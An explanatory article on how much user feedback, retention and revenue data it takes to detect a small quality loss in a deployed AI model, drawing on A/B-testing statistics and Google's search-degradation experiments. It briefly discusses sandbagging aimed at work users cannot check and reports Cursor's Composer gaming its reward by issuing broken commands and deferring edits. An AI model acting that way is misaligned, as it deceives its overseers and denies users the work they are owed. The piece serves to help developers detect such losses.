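# Can user feedback reveal that an AI model is quietly underperforming?

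## What signals does a deployed model produce, and what is statistical power?

After a company releases an AI model, it learns how well the model works partly from users. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, complain, ask the same question again, come back the next day or cancel a subscription. Developers collect these signals, known as deployment feedback, and use them alongside their own test results to decide whether a new version is better than the old one.

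The quality of a model's output can also fall. Degradation is any such loss, whatever its cause, measured against a reference level of quality called the baseline. If a chatbot starts to return gibberish, its users notice within minutes. If one answer in fifty is now wrong where it used to be right, they may not notice, since each person sees only a few answers and often cannot check them. The combined feedback of all users might reveal a loss of that size, depending on what the signals measure and how many arrive.

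### The signals

Ratings are the most direct signal, but they are rare. Several teams with access to real usage have published how often users give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the Meta AI chatbot, where users can attach a heart, or Love Reaction, to a message. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Tencent, sampled a Chinese consumer assistant. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenHands, a coding agent that asks users for one to five stars each time it stops work. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) provides an older figure, from 2022 conversations with Meta's research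 chatbot BlenderBot 3.

| Product | Signal | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Google coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | Love Reaction | About 0.1% of messages |
| Chinese assistant (Hong and colleagues) | Dislike | 0.16% of sessions |
| OpenHands (Chen and colleagues) | Stars, on request | About 5% of sessions |
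| BlenderBot 3 (Xu and colleagues) | Thumbs up or down | About 2% of messages liked, 2% disliked |

The denominators differ, so only the orders of magnitude can be compared. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 and 73.4% in November were thumbs up. It also warns that raters are self-selected and that their conversations may differ from ordinary ones.

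User ratings track the quality of a model's answers, but each rating is very noisy. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers independently judge BlenderBot's messages. The crowdworkers called 89.7% of the liked messages good, compared with 82.5% of the unrated messages and 53.2% of those that users had flagged as nonsensical.

A side-by-side preference is a user's comparison of two answers to the same prompt. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examined the 2023 version of ChatGPT, in which a user who regenerated an answer could mark the new one as better, worse or the same. The developer decides when to ask for a comparison, and so largely controls how often it receives one. These preferences are about as direct as ratings, and they remove one source of noise because both answers respond to the same prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists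 them, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns, among the metrics of the small A/B tests the company runs before a release.

People complain in the conversation itself more often than they leave ratings, but how often depends heavily on what counts as a complaint. *WildFeedback* (2024) found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 multi-turn conversations, about 9%, but it counts requests such as "revise it" as dissatisfaction. At Google, a language model labelled about 7% of developers' turns as negative in tone. Hong and colleagues searched for fixed phrases of displeasure, had a model verify the matches, and found 199 complaints in 40,000 sessions, about 0.5%.

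Those same sessions contained 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones, but 65 dislikes, or more than 200 retries per dislike. A participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what keeps people from giving chatbots useful feedback, said, "I just reprompt it, it's easier." But retries are ambiguous. A person may rephrase a question because the answer was bad, or because it made clear what they really wanted to ask.

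Every message produces usage data, but that data can be misleading. Henley (2024), in *Evaluating your AI models in the wild*, describes a Microsoft feature that people used several times in a row. More detailed logging showed that they were accepting its suggestions, immediately undoing them, and trying again because the first attempt had failed. More specific measures of behaviour avoid some of this problem. The coding company Cursor tracks whether its model's edits survive in the user's code and whether the user's next message is a dissatisfied one. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that in an A/B test of Cursor's Composer model, edit survival rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, so developers evidently care about changes of that size.

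Retention, the share of users who come back, covers all users but can only be measured later, so Nam and colleagues call it a lagging signal. They found only a weak correlation (0.15) between the tone of a developer's messages in one four-week period and whether the developer returned in the next. At Meta, users whose first-day thumbs-down ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. Both figures are correlations, and people leave a product for many reasons besides bad answers. Revenue is an even slower and less direct signal, because subscribers decide whether to pay only once a month, or once a year for companies with annual contracts, and price and competitors also affect those decisions.

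### Three causes of degradation

Some degradation is accidental, caused for example by a bug in the software that serves the model. Some results from a developer's choice, such as switching to a smaller model or allowing less computation per answer to save money. A model might also deliberately perform worse than it could, which is called sandbagging. Sabotage is a broader term for any deliberate action by a model that damages the work it was given. It includes planting a flaw in a program as well as sandbagging on writing it.

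The line between accidental and deliberate underperformance is not always clear. Cursor trains Composer on rewards derived from real users' behaviour, and at first it discarded every case in which the model issued an invalid command to a software tool. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward formula did not penalise code it never wrote. Jackson and colleagues caught this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the formula. They describe the broken commands as deliberate, but both behaviours could equally be called accidents of reward design, and neither requires the model to have had a plan.

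A two-point fall in the average thumbs-up rate looks the same whether it comes from a bug, cost-cutting or something else. But the cause may affect which requests get worse responses. A bug affects any request that passes through the faulty code, and a developer who cuts costs knows what changed and can measure it. A model that underperformed on purpose could, in principle, do so only on work that users can't check.

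### Validity and power

Feedback will reveal a loss of quality, whatever the cause, only if the signal moves when quality falls and someone can tell that movement from noise. The first condition is validity, and the second is statistical power. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) uses the terms common in web experiments. It says a good metric needs directionality, meaning that its sign agrees with the real effect on users, and sensitivity, the ability to detect an effect that exists. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports a trade-off between the two.

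More data increases statistical power but does not make a signal more valid. When Han and colleagues trained a model aggressively to earn Love Reactions, the reactions rose by 28% in a live test, but the model's helpfulness score, assigned by a second model trained on expert judgments, fell by 16%. Anyone tracking only Love Reactions would have concluded with high statistical confidence that the model had improved.

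### A small A/B test

Power is easiest to see in an example. An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their outcomes. Suppose that users of the old version give a thumbs up in 75% of their ratings, and that each version, or arm, collects 1,200 ratings. (Both numbers are assumptions, though 75% is close to the rate for Claude.)

Two identical versions would still not score exactly the same, because chance decides which users rate which answers. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. If a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as 0, a single rating has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the share of thumbs up. Here the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The difference between two arms of n ratings each has a standard error of √(2σ²/n), or about 1.8 percentage points here.

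By convention, analysts call a difference statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which here is 3.5 points. Tests of two identical versions will show a difference that large 5% of the time, and each such result is a false positive.

If the new version is truly worse, with a thumbs-up rate of 73%, the measured gap will scatter around two points and exceed 3.5 points in only about one test in five. This proportion is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. If the true loss were five points, the power would be about 80%. Five points is therefore this test's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that it detects with a chosen power, here 80%.

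A short rule gives the same answer without the intermediate steps. To detect a true difference δ with 80% power and a two-sided 5% threshold, each arm needs

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

observations. In the example, 16 × 0.1875 is 3, and 3 divided by 0.05² is 1,200. Lehr (1992) proposed the rule in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* as something for pharmaceutical statisticians to memorise, and Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe it as widely adopted in industry.

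The 16 comes from two distances on the bell curve. A measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as statistically significant. For 80% of possible results to exceed that line, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors past it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. So δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or 2.80 × √(2σ²/n). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ², or 15.7σ²/δ². The coefficient rises to 21 for 90% power, and to 30 for 90% power with a 1% threshold. Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many observations.

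The live test at Meta shows how hard it is to detect a change in a rare signal. A model trained more gently for Love Reactions raised their rate by 9.7%, from 0.1% of messages to 0.1097%. With a million prompts in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from 0.0007 to 0.0187 percentage points, which only just excludes zero. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. By the rule of 16, the minimum detectable effect of such a test is about 13% of the baseline rate, so the test would miss a true change of 9.7% more than 40% of the time.

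Even that is probably optimistic, because the team assigned users at random but treated each prompt as an independent observation. Prompts from the same user are correlated, since someone who likes giving hearts will give several. Zhou and colleagues show that ignoring such correlation understates the variance. After they corrected for it, the required length of one experiment rose from the one week calculated with the standard formula to four weeks.

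### When a test finds no significant difference

In the earlier example with 1,200 ratings per arm, if the new version scores one point lower than the old, the difference is not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of about 2.5, so the data are compatible with both a serious degradation and a modest improvement. "No significant difference" means only that the test did not detect a difference, and a test with low power detects few of the differences that exist.

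Statisticians have warned for decades against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. A conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* adds that a non-significant p-value cannot distinguish an absent effect from data too insensitive to show one. Yet a review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that misunderstandings of significance tests and confidence intervals were widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

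Chen and colleagues tested a change that made OpenHands summarise older parts of a conversation sooner, which saves money. Star ratings showed no significant difference, and they concluded that the change saved money without degrading the user's experience. They had at least 150 ratings per arm. Assuming that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 stars, 150 per arm give a minimum detectable effect of about 0.4 stars on a five-star scale. Their method of filling in missing ratings with a model's predictions narrows confidence intervals by nearly 40% on average, which would lower the minimum to roughly a quarter of a star. The change may well have been harmless, but a loss of a tenth of a star would most likely have produced the same finding.

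## How many ratings does it take to notice a small loss of quality?

Suppose that users rate 1% of a chatbot's answers, and that 10% of those ratings are thumbs-down. A change to the model then makes it slightly worse, and the thumbs-down rate rises to 11%. To detect the rise in an A/B test, the developer needs 16σ²/δ² ratings in each arm, where σ² is the variance of a rating (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) and δ is the rise in the thumbs-down rate (0.01). That comes to 14,400 ratings. Since users rate only 1% of answers, each arm must serve 1.44 million answers to collect them.

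If the rate rises only to 10.1%, which is one extra thumbs-down per thousand ratings, δ is ten times smaller and the test needs a hundred times as much data.

| Thumbs-down rate rises from 10% to | Ratings per arm | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3,600 | 360,000 |
| 11% | 14,400 | 1.44 million |
| 10.5% | 57,600 | 5.76 million |
| 10.1% | 1.44 million | 144 million |

Real products may need more than this. *Who's in Charge?* covers a sample of more than 560,000 Claude ratings from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 20% were thumbs-down. That rate raises the variance to 0.16 and the first requirement from 14,400 ratings to about 26,000. If users also rated only 0.6% of answers, as at Google, each arm would have to serve 4.3 million answers to collect that many. Hong and colleagues sampled a Chinese assistant on which 0.16% of sessions contained a dislike. Noticing a rise of one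 tenth in that rate would take about a million sessions per arm.

The 99% of answers that nobody rates don't help much unless the loss of quality also changes how often people rate. A developer could measure thumbs-down as a share of all answers instead of rated answers, and look for a rise from 0.1% to 0.11%. By the same rule, detecting that rise takes 1.6 million answers per arm, slightly more than when using only rated answers.

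How long it takes to collect 144 million answers per arm depends on the product. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If all of that traffic were in the test, both arms would be complete in under three hours. A service that gives a million answers a day would need more than nine months. For a company's internal tool, even the one-point rise may be too small to detect. Nam and colleagues counted about 200 ratings from 372 developers over nine weeks. Ten thousand equally active developers would give about 5,400 in the same period. With a 10% thumbs-down rate, a test that used all of those ratings could detect a rise of about 2.3 points.

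All of these figures assume that the two versions run at the same time. Comparing this month's ratings with last month's is much less reliable, because ratings drift. Claude's thumbs-up rate was 83.5% in August 2025 and 81.2% in September. With about 43,000 sampled ratings in each month, chance would typically produce a difference of about a quarter of a point, so the drop was not just chance. The model, the users, or which users chose to rate could have changed, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

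### Several ratings from one person

The rule of 16 treats every rating as independent, but ratings from the same person are correlated, so a second one adds less information than a first rating from someone new. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from stable differences between people. If each user gives m ratings, the variance of the average is larger than for independent ratings by a factor called the design effect:

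1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of m ratings from one person. That variance has m variance terms, each equal to σ², and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each equal to ρσ². If the ratings were independent, the total would be mσ². Dividing the actual total by mσ² gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five ratings per user and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the test for a one-point rise needs about 31,700 ratings per arm instead of 14,400. However many ratings one user gives, they count for at most 1/ρ independent ratings, or about 3.3 here.

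Published values of ρ vary widely. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.2, but its clusters are groups of different people, such as students in one seminar. Repeated ratings by the same person should be more alike. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), participants rated messages written by a language model, and the correlations were 0.54 to 0.82 for most questions and 0.23 for perceived empathy. That research study used graded scales rather than a product's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so a ρ of 0.3 is a guess. If ρ were 0.6, collecting five ratings per user would multiply the number of ratings required by 3.4.

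A few very active raters further increase the number of ratings needed. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a stroke study, adjusts the formula for clusters of unequal size by replacing m with m(1 + cv²), where cv is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. If users give five ratings on average, with a standard deviation of five, the design effect rises from 2.2 to 3.7. The developer can limit this increase by giving each user equal weight or by capping the number of ratings counted per user.

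Zhou and colleagues also simulated the effect of ignoring this correlation, in experiments where each user had about five sessions. The standard formula gave a sample size of 1,472 sessions per arm, while a formula that allowed for correlation gave 2,246. With the smaller number, power fell from about 81% to between 68% and 76%, depending on whether the experiment had fewer users or fewer sessions per user. Observations can also be correlated because they involve the same item. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) gives the example of a million ad views that involve only 10,000 people and 1,000 distinct ads. Chatbot ratings could be correlated in the same way when many people ask about the same news story or exam question.

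### A small test arm

Developers have good reason to show a new version to few people, since it might be bad. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how large platforms usually pick a random slice of their users, for example 100 of 1,000 groups, and divide only that slice between the old and new versions. OpenAI's pre-release tests are also small.

The developer could instead compare the small group with everyone else, but this at most halves the number of ratings that group needs compared with using two equal groups. The variance of the difference between two averages is σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂, and a huge comparison group makes the second term negligible without changing the first. The group with the new version therefore still needs at least 7,200 ratings to detect a one-point rise and 720,000 to detect a rise of a tenth of a point. Suppose a service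 gives ten million answers a day, sends 1% of them to the new version, and receives one rating per hundred answers. The new version would collect 1,000 ratings a day, reaching 7,200 in about a week and 720,000 in about two years.

For a fixed number of participants, a difference is harder to detect when the groups are uneven. The stroke study expected three patients on one treatment for every one on the other, so its planners raised the sample from 600 to 798. A 99-to-1 split would need 25 times as many participants as an even one. For an online service, the larger total adds little burden because most of those people use the product as usual, and the main constraint is how many people can be given the new version.

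### One outcome per user

Retention can be measured even for users who never leave a rating, but each user supplies only one outcome per period (they return or they don't), however many answers they read. If half of all users return (an assumed figure), the variance is 0.25, and detecting a fall of one percentage point takes 40,000 users per arm.

A small loss of quality would probably move retention by much less than a point. At Meta, a thumbs-down ratio 10 points higher was associated with 7% lower odds of staying active. Suppose, generously, that this correlation is entirely causal and scales down in proportion. Then a one-point rise in thumbs-down lowers the odds of returning by 0.7%, which takes retention from 50% to about 49.8%. Detecting that drop takes about 1.2 million users per arm, while detecting the same loss of quality through ratings takes 14,400 independent ratings. Retention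 can still be useful for detecting large losses, or for products with very many users.

Revenue has a different problem, because most users pay nothing and a few pay a great deal. Charette and Boudreault (2025), in *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests*, simulated this kind of spending with 100,000 people per arm and a true difference of 5% in the average. A standard test found the difference in about 4% of runs, no better than its intended rate of false positives. When they removed the highest and lowest 1% of values from each arm, the test found the difference in 29% of runs. But the test then no longer measures average spending, and a developer who discards the biggest spenders can't see whether those users are leaving.

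### Adjusting for what users did before

Much of the noise in a test comes from differences between people that existed before it began. If the new version happens to get more habitual complainers, it will look worse than it is. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced a correction known as CUPED, which has since become routine at large technology companies. For each user it replaces the outcome Y with

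Y − θ(X − X̄)

where X is the same user's behaviour before the test, X̄ is the average of X over all users, and θ is the slope of the line that best predicts Y from X. A user who gave many thumbs-down before the test now counts against the new version only for giving more than that history predicts. Random assignment means that the two arms have the same X on average, so the correction removes noise without biasing the comparison.

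With the best choice of θ, the variance shrinks to 1 − r² of its original size, where r is the correlation between X and Y. If r is 0.7, the factor is 0.51, and the example needs about 7,300 ratings per arm instead of 14,400. Deng and colleagues reported a variance reduction of about 50% in experiments at Bing. Charette and Boudreault of Shopify call correlations of 0.62 to 0.83 typical for online experiments under good conditions, which would reduce variance by 38% to 69%. They add that the benefit disappears when users are new or their history doesn't predict the outcome.

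Later refinements bring smaller gains and guard against mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that one common way of computing θ more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance. For tests with more than two arms, they recommend computing X̄ over all the arms rather than only the two being compared. This cut the variance by a further 10% in one of the five experiments they show. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (2024) extends the idea to data from the test period. Using such data can hide part of a loss of quality. If bad answers make people retry more, adjusting for retries during the test subtracts part of the effect the test is meant to find.

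The assumed ρ of 0.3 gives a rough estimate of how well CUPED would work on thumbs ratings. For users who rated one answer before the test and one during it, r is 0.3, and the adjustment reduces the required sample by 9%. For users with five ratings in each period, r is 0.68 and the reduction is 46%, which brings the design effect down from 2.2 to about 1.2, because CUPED removes the stable differences between people that cause the design effect. But at one rating per hundred answers, five earlier ratings imply about 500 earlier answers, and few users will have that much history. The developer would have to rely on other earlier behaviour, such as how often each person used to retry, which may predict ratings poorly.

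A more common signal could reduce the required sample far more. At Google, a language model could classify the tone of every message that followed an answer, about 83% of the total, and it labelled about 7% of all messages negative. Detecting a one-point rise in that share takes about 10,400 messages per arm if they are independent, rather than 1.44 million answers. Tone is a less direct measure, though. Nam and colleagues' labels agreed with human judgment in 75% of the cases they checked, and many people won't sound annoyed after a bad answer. If only one newly bad answer in four produced a negative message, the test would need sixteen times as many messages, or about 167,000, which is still far fewer than the ratings require.

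### How much loss a clean result leaves possible

The same formula can run in the other direction, from the size of a test to the loss it could miss. Solving n = 16σ²/δ² for δ gives

δ = 4σ/√n

With the assumed 10% thumbs-down rate, σ is 0.3 and the minimum detectable rise is 1.2/√n, where n is the number of ratings. A hundred times more ratings make the test ten times more sensitive. But the minimum detectable rise corresponds to n × 1.2/√n = 1.2√n extra bad answers, a number that grows with the number of ratings.

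| Ratings per arm | Minimum detectable rise | Extra bad answers among those rated | Extra bad answers in the whole arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 120 | 12,000 |
| 1 million | 0.12 points | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| 100 million | 0.012 points | 12,000 | 1.2 million |

A "bad" answer here is one that users would give a thumbs-down if they rated it. The last column assumes that unrated answers get worse at the same rate as rated ones. If users fail to recognise some faulty answers, the true totals are higher.

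A test with 80% power misses a loss equal to the minimum detectable rise one time in five, so a non-significant result doesn't rule out a loss of that size. After the test, the confidence interval gives the range of losses still consistent with the data. If two arms of a million ratings each show identical thumbs-down rates, the 95% interval still includes up to about 830 extra thumbs-down in the new arm. If the new version looks slightly worse but the difference falls just short of significance, the interval extends to about 1,660.

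These calculations also assume that the developer checks the data once, at a sample size fixed in advance, and that the loss is spread evenly over all traffic. Repeated checks require sequential tests, and a loss confined to a few users or topics is harder to detect because the rest of the traffic dilutes it. The calculations account only for random error. With a hundred million ratings per arm, the developer is looking for a difference of about one rating in 8,000, and a logging fault that loses slightly more thumbs-down ratings in one arm than the other could easily produce a difference that large. Comparing two identical versions (an A/A test) can expose some of these faults.

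The number of extra bad answers that can go undetected grows with √n only within the test. After the release, the loss reaches every user, and the total grows in direct proportion to use. Suppose the developer tests with a million ratings per arm, finds nothing, and releases the new version, which then gives users ten billion answers. An undetected rise of 0.12 points would mean 12 million extra bad answers. If the test had covered ten billion answers per arm, the smallest rise it could detect would have meant 1.2 million.

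## Do usage and revenue fall when a product is deliberately made worse?

A developer can't use the rule of 16 to estimate how far usage falls when quality does, and the earlier estimate for retention relied on a correlation that may not be causal. A company can measure the effect on usage and retention directly by making its product worse for some people and comparing them with everyone else. Google has done this to its search engine several times. Some of the results came out in an antitrust trial, and Google published others.

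### Google's degraded rankings

In 2020 Google studied what happened when it degraded large components of its ranking system, such as the one that handles synonyms, for about three months. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, reports that quality fell by one point on Google's internal scale and global search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%.

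The scale runs from 0 to 100 and summarises human raters' judgments of sample queries and results. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president for search, testified that dropping Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point, so the court equated one point with losing twice the information in Wikipedia. The effect on users would be smaller than this suggests, because other pages would answer many of the same questions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), the economist Michael Whinston, who testified for the government, cited Eric Lehman of Google as saying that the company hopes to gain about one point a year. By that measure, a one-point loss would undo roughly a year of hoped-for progress.

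According to Whinston, Google ran several of these experiments, which it called ablations. In each, it turned off one element of the ranking algorithm for part of its traffic and measured the drop in points and the number of queries lost. It then plotted lost traffic against lost points, so the published range seems to describe a relationship across multiple experiments rather than the result of one. Whinston also testified that the loss Google's slide labelled as revenue was really a percentage of queries.

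The court concluded that Google could let quality decline significantly without losing significant revenue, and compared this to a monopolist's power to raise prices. It also noted Nayak's warning that the relationship might not stay linear for larger losses, and that Google might lose much more traffic than the experiments suggest if search became much worse. The warning matters because Whinston had extrapolated when he told the court that even a four-point loss would not reduce Google's 89.2% market share by much. A straight line through the published figures implies a loss of 2.6% to 4% of queries, but the true figure could be much higher if the experiments tested only smaller declines.

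### A dispute about what counts as large

Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who says he set up the experiments, disputed the court's reading in May 2025 posts collected by the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable. He wrote that the judge had mistaken big numbers for small ones, and that people attempt fewer tasks when search results get worse. He added that the quality score and the growth figures are both very noisy, so the correlation between them "substantially understates the underlying effects". His job at Google may bias him, but it also gave him first-hand knowledge of the experiments. He never saw their effect on advertising revenue, because Google keeps those figures from its search engineers.

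Both sides can be right about the size of the effect. Google's advertising revenue in 2021 was more than $146 billion, and 0.66% to 0.99% of that is about $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. An engineer whose work prevents such a loss has good reason to call it big. The court was asking whether users would go elsewhere, and about 99% of the usage remained. The court's comparison is more relevant to a developer who hopes to notice degradation from usage. A loss of quality equal to a year's progress reduced usage by about 1%, which would be hard to detect in monthly totals without a controlled comparison.

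Moulton's point about noise has a statistical basis. Suppose that Google fitted a line to the plot to estimate how much usage each point of quality is worth. Errors in the quality scores would flatten the line, and the estimated loss per point would equal the true loss multiplied by

V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the true quality changes across the experiments and E is the variance of the errors in measuring them. If V and E were equal, the true loss would be twice the estimate, or 1.3% to 2% per point. Noise in the usage figures would make the slope less certain but would not flatten it.

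It is unclear whether the errors were anywhere near that large. Turning off a major ranking component should change the score by much more than the raters' error, and if it did, the line would be nearly right. The plot could settle this, but the slide deck containing it, exhibit UPX1082, is missing from the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2023), the department's list of the trial exhibits it has posted. Even if the estimate were doubled, about 98% of usage would remain after a one-point loss.

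### Google without the news

*EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Google hid results from European press publishers for 1% of its users in Italy, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Croatia. Another 1% saw the normal service. The experiment ran from 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, and users stayed in the same group throughout so that they had time to change their habits. It covered 13,409 web domains across Search, Google News and Discover (a feed of recommended articles). Clicks on the affected publishers fell by at least 96% on each product.

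Google had an interest in a low number because it was negotiating payments to publishers under EU copyright law. But it had first run a placebo experiment that changed nothing for either group, to check that the groups were comparable. According to an August 2025 update to Liu's *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (2025), the outside firm Coalfire confirmed that Google had set up the experiment and done the calculations accurately.

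These are the differences between the two groups over the last four weeks, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Product | Daily users | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.77% [−0.97, −0.58] | +0.02% [−0.48, +0.52] |
| Discover | −5.47% [−5.77, −5.16] | −2.03% [−3.16, −0.91] |
| Google News | +1.54% [−0.55, +3.62] | Carries no ads |

On Search, usage fell slightly and revenue showed no change. Liu attributes this to people using Google less for news but still using it for commercial queries, which earn the money. The intervals support this explanation. A revenue loss as large as the 0.77% loss of users lies well outside the interval for revenue, so the missing visits must have been worth less than average. Revenue can therefore stay flat while a product gets worse at something people use it for, if advertisers don't care about that use.

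When Google removed the same publishers from Discover and Search, Discover lost seven times the share of users that Search did. Someone who opens a feed of articles and finds no news has much less reason to return than someone who uses a search engine mainly to find shops and weather forecasts. So no single rate converts a loss of quality into a loss of usage, even within one company.

The response was also slow. The number of daily Search users fell for more than a month before levelling off. Discover was still losing users when the experiment ended, and a curve Liu fitted to the data levels off at a loss of 7.3%. A test of a week or two would have caught only part of the effect. Users who change accounts or cookies can also hide some of the loss. When Liu counted only accounts and browser cookies that were older than the experiment, the loss on Search was 0.97% instead of 0.77%.

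### What the revenue test could detect

Liu is too optimistic in writing that the confidence intervals indicate that effects on search revenue as small as 0.50% "would have been detected". The interval extends 0.50 points (1.96 standard errors) either side of the estimate, so a measured loss must be at least 0.50% to be statistically significant. If the true loss were exactly 0.50%, the measured loss would fall below that threshold about half the time, and the test would miss it.

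For 80% power the true loss must be 2.80 standard errors, so the minimum detectable effect was

0.50% × 2.80/1.96 ≈ 0.71%

The interval excludes a loss much larger than half a percent, which would be useful if Google had decided in advance that half a percent was the largest loss it could accept.

The count of daily users was much more sensitive, with a minimum detectable effect of about 0.28% by the same calculation. Detecting an effect that small in revenue would have required six to seven times as much data, presumably because the amount Google earns from each person varies far more than whether they visit.

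Even the user count was too noisy within some countries. The estimated change in the Netherlands was −0.04%, with an interval from −0.73% to +0.65%. If the number of Dutch users had really fallen by 0.77%, the overall figure, a test of that precision would have found a significant loss only about 60% of the time. Belgium and Denmark also showed no significant loss on Search. If Google had run the experiment in only one of those three countries, it could have reported that removing the news made no detectable difference to usage.

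These figures also give an idea of how hard it would be to detect degraded rankings through revenue. If a one-point quality loss costs 0.66% to 0.99% of revenue, as the court reported, and revenue is as noisy as in the news experiment, a test of the same size would detect the loss 73% to 97% of the time. If the effect is proportional, a loss of a tenth of a point, or a fifth of Wikipedia on the court's scale, would reduce revenue by less than 0.1%. Detecting it would take at least 52 times as many users. Each group in the news experiment contained 1% of users, so each group in the new test would need more than half of all users, which is impossible. Google would have to run the test in more countries or find a less noisy measure. If daily users fell by the same proportion as revenue, a test that counted them instead would need only 8% to 18% of users in each group.

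### When worse results increase usage

Usage can even rise when a product gets worse. The total number of queries is the number of tasks people attempt times the number of queries per task. Bad results discourage people from attempting tasks, as Moulton observed, but they also make people search again. If people attempted 2% fewer tasks and needed 3% more queries per task (both figures are assumptions), total queries would rise by about 0.9%. A company that treated queries as a sign of satisfaction would record an improvement. Moulton wrote that Google tries to count extra searches for the same task as a negative, and he warned that short-term and long-term measures of usage can move in opposite directions.

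Something similar happened in the news experiment. Some people who found no news on Search then typed "news" or "google news" and ended up on Google News, which had also lost its European publishers. In Spain, the number of daily Google News users rose by a statistically significant 11.7%. Clicks on results in Google News fell overall, so more people visited a product that had become less useful to them.

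Clicks are also ambiguous because a search engine may answer a question directly on the results page. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft asked trained judges to review whole search sessions, including video recordings, and decide whether each search had succeeded. In this sample, which deliberately included many difficult sessions, 53% of the searches without a click succeeded and 6.5% of those with a click failed.

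The team then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from behaviour such as scrolling and rephrased queries. Across about 4,000 experiments, the predicted success rate changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as the number of sessions per user. Hwang and colleagues point out that this ratio doesn't translate into a difference in sample size. Some of the significant results will also be false positives, and nobody knows how many of the 4,000 changes really affected users. But the result fits the evidence from Google that how much people use a search engine depends only weakly on how well it works.

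Improvements seem to have similarly modest effects. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes an A/B test on 1% of traffic at the Chinese search company Baidu, which compared its existing search engine with a new AI-based system. The new system raised the number of daily users by 1.85% and page views by 1.04%. People also changed their queries 1.45% less often, which makes it more likely that the extra page views came from satisfied users rather than people who had to keep looking. Without a separate measure of quality, though, it is hard to know how much better the answers had become.

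### Why people stay

A simple model helps explain the weak response. People leave a product when its quality drops by more than its lead over the best alternative plus the trouble of switching. A small drop therefore drives away only the people for whom that sum is even smaller.

If users' margins are spread evenly between 0 and 100 points on a quality scale, each point of loss drives away 1% of users. But if most people's margins are close to ten points, the first few points of loss drive away almost no one, while the tenth drives away many. This would produce the kind of nonlinearity that Nayak described. An experiment that reduces quality by only a point or two cannot show how close the company is to such a threshold.

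The trial record contains several reasons to think that a leading search engine can get worse without losing many users. The District Court found that Google was the best search engine available, with a large lead on mobile devices. It could therefore get somewhat worse and still be better than its rivals. Google was also the default search engine on Apple and Android phones, and many people never change that setting. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who founded a rival called Neeva, testified that it is "tricky" to get people into the habit of using a new product. Neeva closed within four years. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, had operated since 2008 but had barely reached a 2% market share.

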